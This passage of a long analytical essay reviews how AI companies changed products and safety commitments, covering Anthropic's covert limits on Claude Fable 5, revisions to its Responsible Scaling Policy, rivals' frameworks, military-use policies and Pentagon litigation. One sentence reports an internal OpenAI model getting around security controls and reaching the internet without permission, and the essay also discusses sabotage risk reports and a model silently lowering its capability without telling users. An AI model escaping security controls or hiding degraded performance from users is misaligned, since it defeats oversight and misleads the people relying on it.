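Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes both, along with Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher who worried that the policy would harm AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The card's examples were much narrower, but the line between frontier development and other AI research is blurry, and a classifier will sometimes draw it in the wrong place.

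Others objected mainly to the silence. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026) that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned AI". The LessWrong essay adds a practical problem. Users had helped Anthropic improve its earlier safeguards by reporting harmless requests that the classifiers had caught. They can't report errors they can't see, so Anthropic would have less reason to fix them, and the limits could spread unnoticed. AI safety researchers told the essayist that they did not know whether the limits covered their own work and were reluctant to use the model. Mowshowitz called the restriction legitimate, even if its purpose was partly competitive, but considered the secrecy a serious mistake.

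The harm would have been hard to detect from outside. After Anthropic made the limits visible, one commenter on the essay reported that Claude had switched to the weaker model while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the commenter would not have known without the notice. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious within days of use, but Fable 5's limits became known within hours only because Anthropic had written them down.

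#### What changed and what stayed

Late on Wednesday 10 June, less than two days after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. It apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers who reach the model through their own software would get a reason for each refusal. The next day Anthropic revised the system card and noted the change in a changelog at the front. The card no longer contains the sentence about invisibility, but one section still describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The same section mentions early prototypes that made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning, so the hidden design was deliberate.

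The restriction itself stayed in force. Anthropic defended it to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, by citing its terms of service and national security. It did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. Fable 5 was withdrawn worldwide later that week under an unrelated US government order, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported its return. In December 2026 the restriction still covered a narrow set of AI development tasks on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Anthropic had also extended it to Opus 5.5, again with a notice to the user, according to its help page for the Opus models.

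When Anthropic made the limits visible, it warned that more harmless requests might trigger the classifiers at first. The revised card says that the company prioritised "robustness and coverage" to launch sooner. Fable's other filters were already oversensitive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) reported that the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a downgrade on the Wednesday after the launch. By September, however, Anthropic listed AI development among the categories with its lowest rates of false positives. It seems that a visible limit could be fairly precise after a few months of work, and that secrecy had mostly allowed an earlier launch.

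### Speed, cost, growth or safety

A company can have one motive for changing a product and another for keeping quiet about it, so the table separates them.

| Case | What the company wanted from the change | Why many users did not know | Time until it withdrew the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Answers that users would like more | OpenAI thought the change too subtle to announce | Three to four days |
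| Searchable chats | More people reading ChatGPT conversations | They missed or misread a checkbox | Unclear, but OpenAI called it short-lived |
| Claude Code's default effort | Shorter waits and lower token use | They missed a pop-up and a changelog entry | About five weeks |
| Fable 5's limits | Less help for other frontier developers | Anthropic hid the limits by design | Under two days for the secrecy; the limits remain |

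The pursuit of growth best describes both OpenAI cases, although neither shows the company knowingly giving up safety to gain users. Before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI measured how much people liked the model but not how much it flattered them, and it relied on the measurement it had. Its account mentions no deadline or rival launch, so there is little sign that it was racing a competitor. Searchable chats would presumably have brought visitors to ChatGPT from Google, but OpenAI dropped the feature as soon as the press noticed the problem.

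It is harder to tell whether cost motivated the change to Claude Code, because lowering the model's effort saves Anthropic computing power and also makes customers' allowances last longer. Anthropic's stated reasons are therefore plausible, but they are also the reasons a company short of chips would prefer to give.

Fable 5's limit on helping rivals build powerful models could reflect either concern about safety or a wish to protect Anthropic's lead. Anthropic had an added commercial reason to protect that lead, having filed confidentially to go public about a week earlier. The restrictions on biology and cybersecurity are better evidence of sincere caution, because Anthropic kept them despite complaints, even though they turn away paying customers and do little to hinder rivals.

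Anthropic said it kept Fable 5's limit on AI development secret partly so it could launch sooner. No law required the limit and no customer had asked for it, so a company that cared only about speed would have launched without one. Anthropic wanted both the limit and the early launch, and it gave up openness to get them.

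## Rewritten safety promises

Users could notice that ChatGPT flattered them or that Claude Code made more mistakes. They can't notice a rewritten safety framework in the same way, because it governs decisions the company hasn't made yet. The changes show up only when the wording of different versions is compared. Anthropic has the longest record of versions. It published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and it keeps the old ones on its website.

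### Anthropic's policy before Claude Opus 4

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, set capability thresholds that required increasingly strict safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, was for models that could help people with modest resources make biological weapons. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

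Anthropic allowed itself one exception, for an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, gives the policy's example of a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. The pause depended on this promise, because without the tests there would be no defined point at which to stop.

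Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came out on 15 October 2024, a week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It kept the commitment to pause but loosened some of the procedures around it. Anthropic admitted that its latest round of tests had finished three days past the three-month deadline. It lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than well. The reason is sensible and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, but the company still relaxed a deadline after missing it.

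The emergency exception also became broader. Anthropic now said that it "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. A careless rival could now trigger the exception, which in the first version had required something close to a rogue developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eleven "most notable" changes for version 2.0 in its changelog, and the wider exception is not among them.

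### Two edits in the spring of 2025

On 31 March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into discrete levels, so it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But Anthropic (2026) described the same version as "minor updates" on the web page where it logs changes, and mentioned the new review without mentioning the promise it replaced. Somebody who read only that page would have thought Anthropic had added a commitment.

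On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Under the old wording, the company would have had to publish tests for ASL-4 by about then. The March version added thresholds beyond ASL-3, including one for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, but thresholds alone would have met only part of that requirement. In 2026 Anthropic still described ASL-4 and higher levels as "largely undefined".

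The second edit came on 14 May, eight days before the launch. ASL-3 included a security standard for protecting model weights from theft. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government, from the threats it had to protect against. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a trick for bypassing the safeguards than from theft by one of a few employees.

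The argument is reasonable for biological weapons. The timing is harder to defend, since Anthropic could have made the same argument in any of the previous months. If it could not yet stop those employees from stealing the weights, the old wording would have required it to strengthen its security or delay Opus 4, but outsiders can't tell whether that was the case. Anthropic called the edit a "minor revision" and published a marked-up copy, so anyone could see what had changed, but they couldn't check why Anthropic changed it when it did.

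### Version 3.0 and the end of the promised pause

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic no longer promised to halt on its own if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It divided its safeguards into those it would maintain whatever its rivals did, including protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and those it recommended for the whole industry. The second group included security good enough to stop theft by the most capable states, which Anthropic had earlier presented as its own future obligation.

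In exchange, the company promised more disclosure. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months with its overall judgment of the danger and its reasons for proceeding. Outside experts would review some of these reports. The company would also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it described as "not hard commitments". In the policy, Anthropic concedes that the roadmap's safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

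In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which had judged its own highest grade of security "currently not possible".

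Fourth, the old policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February, days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with one for a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic had previously used that measure for a more extreme threshold, AI R&D-5.

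Anthropic removed a threshold as its models were reaching it, which is the pattern critics expect. But it had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, having promised such reports in advance because it didn't trust its own judgment about the threshold. That report was much of what crossing the threshold would have required. Anthropic therefore gave up an obligation it was largely meeting, along with the heavier ones that might have followed.

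### The appendix on competitors

The remainder of Anthropic's promise to delay is in Appendix A, which describes three situations. Two of them concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that passes the new research threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

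Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and only one rival can show that its safeguards are strong. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, so it doesn't have the duty to wait that a clear leader would have. It also can't say that all its competitors are careful, so it has no duty to match their safeguards before proceeding. In this position, one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from every commitment to delay. It must try to copy the careful rival's affordable safeguards, but it can keep building and selling in the meantime.

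Anthropic also gives this situation as its reason for the rewrite, so the appendix is weakest in the case the company thinks most likely. But if Anthropic justifies a decision to proceed largely by comparing itself with its rivals, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over who sits on the board, must both approve the Risk Report. The company must also publish its analysis of those rivals and say what it has done to seek regulation.

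In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written summary in Swedish. This second-hand evidence is weak and doesn't establish that Anthropic had accepted a duty to delay.

### Four revisions after February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and its policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 of 8 July as the latest. Some of the edits tightened the rules. In April the company allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. After readers questioned the February text, it also added a sentence saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, which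 is accurate because the company was already free to pause in those cases.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* guarantees fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to everyone with regular clearance. In February, Anthropic had described employees with regular clearance as a check on excessive redaction, because they could compare the public report with the full one. The remaining staff still get a lightly redacted version, and Anthropic now has to disclose in general terms what it removed from the public report.

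The July version also revised the research threshold again. If AI tools tripled the speed of AI research while progress from every other source fell to a third of its former rate, overall progress would stay the same (one third times three), so under the July wording Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may simply continue, and it wants the threshold to detect a runaway acceleration. But a company might depend on its models for most of its progress without crossing the threshold, and the external review and the first two commitments in the appendix apply only to models that cross it. Anthropic listed the changes to its thresholds openly, in both the changelog and its August *Risk Report* (2026).

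The softer goals have produced some results. One goal in the Roadmap was to develop an internal method for finding ways around the safeguards on biological and chemical weapons that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme combined. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it would do this by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, though Anthropic judged the result itself.

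### The White House pledges

In March 2025, Anthropic removed the White House pledges from its website, which was a smaller matter than the policy but a quieter change. President Trump, who had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January, was a likelier influence on the removal than Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week earlier.

When the Midas Project drew attention to the missing page, Anthropic replied that it remained committed to the pledges and that its transparency pages already reflected the work. It said it would add a section showing where its practices matched them. That section is now the archived page on voluntary commitments described earlier, so Anthropic restored the substance elsewhere. Nothing suggests that it changed a safety practice when it took the original page down. For a few days, however, an outsider who wanted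 to hold the company to its pledges would have had to find an old copy of the page.

### OpenAI's competitor clause and its mission

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. That version made no allowance for what competitors did, but the version of 15 April 2025 added one. OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models the next day.

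Most press coverage of the clause said only that OpenAI might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. The framework also requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that the situation has arisen, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. Its announcement listed these conditions too, but referred only to a rival releasing a system, while the framework also covers a rival that has developed one without releasing it.

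These conditions are stricter than the headlines suggest, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and one of them gets easier to meet as the danger grows. Once a rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second model with weak safeguards adds less risk than the first did, because anyone who wants such help can already get it. OpenAI could then truthfully say that its own release had barely changed the overall risk. If each company reasons this way, they can all lower their safeguards in turn, with each one adding little risk on its own. OpenAI must still stay more protective than the rival, but this only requires it to do better than the worst performer.

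The change to OpenAI's mission statement has no such operating rules attached. Earlier tax filings gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. OpenAI finished restructuring its business as a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025, weeks before the filing became public, so the removal of the phrase about financial return may be more informative than the removal of "safely".

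However, the new wording was already in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" and discusses safety at length elsewhere. The filing may just have adopted the company's usual sentence. OpenAI did not announce the edit, and no decision about a model is known to have depended on it, so it is weak evidence about safety practice.

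### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, changed a few words in its policy on pausing. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it "would" put deployment or development on hold, or take further steps, such as more precise tests, to make sure no model reached a dangerous level unprotected. In the version of 4 February 2025, DeepMind said its response "may" include a hold. It also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google made Gemini 2.0 widely available on 5 February.

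DeepMind's first wording promised either a hold or an alternative. The revised wording dropped that promise.

Meta published its first framework one day before DeepMind's revision, with firmer wording on halting. It said it would stop developing a model whose risk was "critical" and could not be mitigated. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it would not qualify if a competitor's model could already do the same. Meta therefore did not need a separate competitor clause.

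### Which changes were quiet

| Change | Date | Nearby event | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic widens its exception for rivals | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later | New version announced, but this change left out of the changelog |
| Google DeepMind softens its pause wording | 4 February 2025 | Wide release of Gemini 2.0, the next day | New version announced |
| Anthropic removes its White House pledges | By early March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a week earlier | None |
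| Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level | 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later | In the changelog, but not in the web notes |
| OpenAI adds a competitor clause | 15 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, the next day | Announced, with its conditions |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | Web notes, changelog and marked-up copy |
| OpenAI loses "safely" from its filing | Public in November 2025 | Corporate restructuring, the month before | None |
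| Anthropic ends its promise to pause alone | 24 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, about three weeks earlier | Announced, with reasons |

The largest retreat was also one of the most openly disclosed. The two undisclosed changes had the least effect on how the companies handled their models. The worst cases of partial disclosure were Anthropic's edits of October 2024 and March 2025. Each time, the company published a list of changes that left out the loosened promise or described only its replacement.

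The launch dates are weaker evidence than they seem because many edits will fall near a launch by chance, as with the privacy policies. The dates matter more when the edited clause applied to the model about to come out, as Anthropic's insider footnote applied to Opus 4. The order of the changes is also informative. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024, DeepMind made its protocols depend on others in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. By the time Anthropic ended its unilateral promise, all three had made their strictest safeguards conditional in some form.

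### The defence of version 3.0

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and the officer responsible for the policy, defended the rewrite in an interview for Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also published a long defence, which critics have quoted and answered. Together they rely on three claims of varying strength.

#### A lone pause would let less careful companies lead

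Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer stopped while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Kaplan said Anthropic had hoped its promises would lead to legislation or a treaty, but that this had not happened. He told Transformer that if the company halted alone, it would lose credibility when it warned about the dangers.

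Transformer accepted that the logic is internally consistent but objected to Anthropic's repeated use of "cannot". A company that could keep a promise but decides the sacrifice is too great "will not" keep it. Williams and Freund agreed with Anthropic that the collective action problem is real, and concluded that the company should therefore push harder for regulation. They added that a pause might have helped solve the problem, because stopping at great sacrifice would have shown governments that Anthropic believed its own warnings. A Risk Report that discloses high risk while justifying a launch is unlikely to have that effect.

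The claim also depends on predictions. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic was arguably ahead of its rivals by then, and worried that others' weaker behaviour could become an excuse for nearly any risk. Even Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has qualified the idea that influence requires being in front. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. Amodei writes that this effect is strongest for the leading company but works to some extent for others.

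The defence is more valuable as evidence of motive than as a forecast. Insiders seldom say on the record that competition changed a safety rule, but here the officer in charge of the rule did. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like". Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, made a comparable statement when he resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Both Leike, a critic with a grievance, and Kaplan, who was defending a policy, described commercial or competitive pressure on safety work.

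#### Rigid thresholds reward understating a model's abilities

Karnofsky argued that if crossing a threshold triggers a ruinous obligation, the people assessing the model will feel pressure to conclude that it hasn't crossed. Williams and Freund list this as one of Anthropic's two main justifications. The difficulty over AI R&D-4 shows how this could happen, because the tests were inconclusive and the answer depended on judgments that Anthropic itself found too subjective.

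This is the most persuasive of the three claims, but it is also an admission that Anthropic's staff could not fully trust the company's own measurements when a lot depended on them. Anthropic said that in doubtful cases, as with ASL-3, it had erred on the side of caution and added the safeguards. Obligations it could meet, then, did not distort its judgment much, and the worry is about those it could not meet.

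Removing the obligation weakens Anthropic's incentive to avoid labeling a model "highly capable", but doesn't eliminate it. The label still triggers outside review of heavily redacted reports, and it can trigger a delay under the appendix. A company that may proceed because its rivals are worse also has a new incentive to judge those rivals harshly.

Williams and Freund compare three options for a company that won't really stop. It could keep the promise and pause, and lose its position. It could keep the promise and later invoke the exception, which would tempt it to play down the added risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They disliked the update at first but now prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Karnofsky also argued for modest goals, saying that a runner trying for a personal best will finish faster than one trying for a world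 record. The comparison suits the Roadmap better than the pause, because failing to pause could harm other people, unlike failing to set a record.

#### The policy always allowed revision

Anthropic said from the start that it would revise the policy, and by October 2024 the policy had an explicit exception in case rivals were careless. On the text alone, this is correct. Williams and Freund agree that the commitments were conditional in principle, though Anthropic put the condition in a footnote.

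They also point out that the starting point changed, even though the old policy already had an exception. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if it found that a rival was reckless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if it finds that its rivals are careful or far behind. Evidence about competitors is usually poor, and when it is missing, the old rule required Anthropic to hold back, while the new one lets it continue.

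Mowshowitz objects to what Anthropic led people to believe. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this couldn't have read the policy. He later said he had meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz thinks people relied on such assurances when making decisions, including whether to support Anthropic, and that the company benefited. He thanks Anthropic for admitting the change before it broke the promise in practice, but he still considers the promise broken.

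Anthropic had the right to revise the document, so revising it was not a breach. But the employees' confident assurances matter more than the footnote in judging whether outsiders should rely on the next version. Mowshowitz now treats Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

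OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Neither OpenAI's delay nor Anthropic's followed from a promise to stop even if competitors continued. The two delays are the best evidence against the view that competition makes a voluntary pause impossible. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after its announcement, but one morning's trading is a poor measure of what a delay costs, particularly when the company was in a strong position at the start.

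Anthropic also set the terms itself. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help develop the next one, while Anthropic would try 14 days. He still called a general halt infeasible and undesirable. Several safety researchers had recently broken with the company over its part in the race to build AI that improves itself. The announcement addressed some of their concerns but included nothing they could enforce.

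In April, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is probably too short to meet that test, but Anthropic said it could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

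## Rewritten limits on military use

A company that loosens its usage policy can sell to customers it used to turn away, and few customers are as large as the US Department of Defense. OpenAI and Google each gave up a published limit on military work and later signed Pentagon contracts that allow any lawful use. Anthropic kept two of its limits, and the government tried to cut it off from federal business.

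### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed military use alongside weapons development as an example of forbidden "activity that has high risk of physical harm". The new version dropped military use and told users not to harm themselves or others, with developing or using weapons as an example. Weapons were still banned, but an army could now use ChatGPT for paperwork or logistics without obviously breaking a rule. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new wording might let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve weapons.

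OpenAI's notice mentioned only improved readability and new "service-specific guidance", according to the business site Verdict. The Intercept reported the change that Friday, two days after it was made. Palazzolo writes in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that it had gone mostly unnoticed until then.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second reason is much more informative, because a company can make a page easier to read without lifting a ban. It is also a fairly respectable reason, since the old wording seemed to rule out even defensive work. But OpenAI could have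 written an exception for cybersecurity and announced it.

The old ban may not have restrained much. In 2023 OpenAI had been unwilling to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it.

### Google's list of things it would not build

Google adopted its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

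On 4 February 2025, the day Google DeepMind softened its wording on pauses, Google published new principles without the list. In them, Google promises human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In a blog post explaining the revision, Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. The post did not mention the list's removal, but The Washington Post reported it the same day.

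Google was franker than OpenAI had been, because the reason it gave could explain the deletion. Google said in its post why it had changed its principles, but readers had to compare the two versions to find out what it had removed.

Neither company gave any warning. Anthropic did give customers five weeks' notice of a change to its usage policy. On 8 October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, to take effect on 12 November, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The exemptions include ordinary frustration and dark fiction.

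That is a better way to change a policy, but the comparison is a little too favorable to Anthropic. Customers can be penalized for breaking a new ban, so a company has an obvious reason to tell them about it. Customers lose nothing when a company deletes a ban, and the people who object are mostly outsiders. Companies will therefore tend to announce tighter rules more clearly than looser ones, even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

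### "All lawful uses"

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Until then, suppliers' usage policies had limited what the military could do with their models, although suppliers often relaxed them for national security work. The new wording would let the military use the models for any legal purpose, regardless of the supplier's policy.

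OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes the clause that lets the department use its system "for all lawful purposes". The company still claimed three red lines, which Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces. They rule out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said it would enforce them by keeping its models in the cloud, behind safety systems it runs itself.

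Whether the clause and the red lines can both hold depends partly on what the law forbids. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, argues that it forbids surprisingly little. Agencies may buy Americans' data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, with some exceptions for phone locations. They used to lack the staff to read every message in a huge database, but an AI model could do it. For autonomous weapons, the main rule is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time.

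OpenAI replied that its contract refers to these laws and policies as they stood when it signed. The post cites Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, who doubted that the published wording fixes them at that date. The post also notes that software in the cloud can steer a drone, much as a remote pilot does. It was written without access to most of the contract, and it acknowledges that the red lines might hold if OpenAI has the right to block lawful uses by technical means. OpenAI had not published any wording that gave it that right.

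On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' models on its classified networks. The German broadcaster DW counted seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and quoted the department's phrase "lawful operational use". Senator Warren's office counted eight, adding Oracle, in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), and complained that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". The department said it aimed to make the military an "AI-first fighting force", according to *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story carried by Hiru News. The story also cites a report that Google's deal covers "any lawful government purpose".

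That phrase would permit some uses that Google's 2018 list ruled out, unless the contract contains limits the public hasn't seen. Google had deleted the list fifteen months earlier, so it had no published promise left to break. When it deleted the list in February 2025, it could not have foreseen Hegseth's order, so the deletion is better evidence of a general wish for defence work than of a plan for this contract.

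### Anthropic keeps two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

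That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. The company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei defended the first by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible in surveillance, and the second by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. The second argument is about current technology, so Anthropic could drop that limit without contradicting itself once its models improve.

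On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel production, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Two days later Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. The company had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic ended its promise to pause the same week.

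On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to the military. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government had never applied the label to an American company before.

### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged its actions in two courts on 9 March. Anthropic won in one court and has so far lost in the other.

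In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation did not fit a law about adversaries who sabotage military systems. She cited as evidence an email that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, sent Amodei a day after the formal designation. Michael wrote of a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

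The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was reviewing a designation under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly, covering "any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function. In the majority's view, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Anthropic cannot switch Claude off remotely, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company advocated regulation.

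Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring subversive, deceptive acts, and thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions on its product. She warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between agreeing and being labelled a threat.

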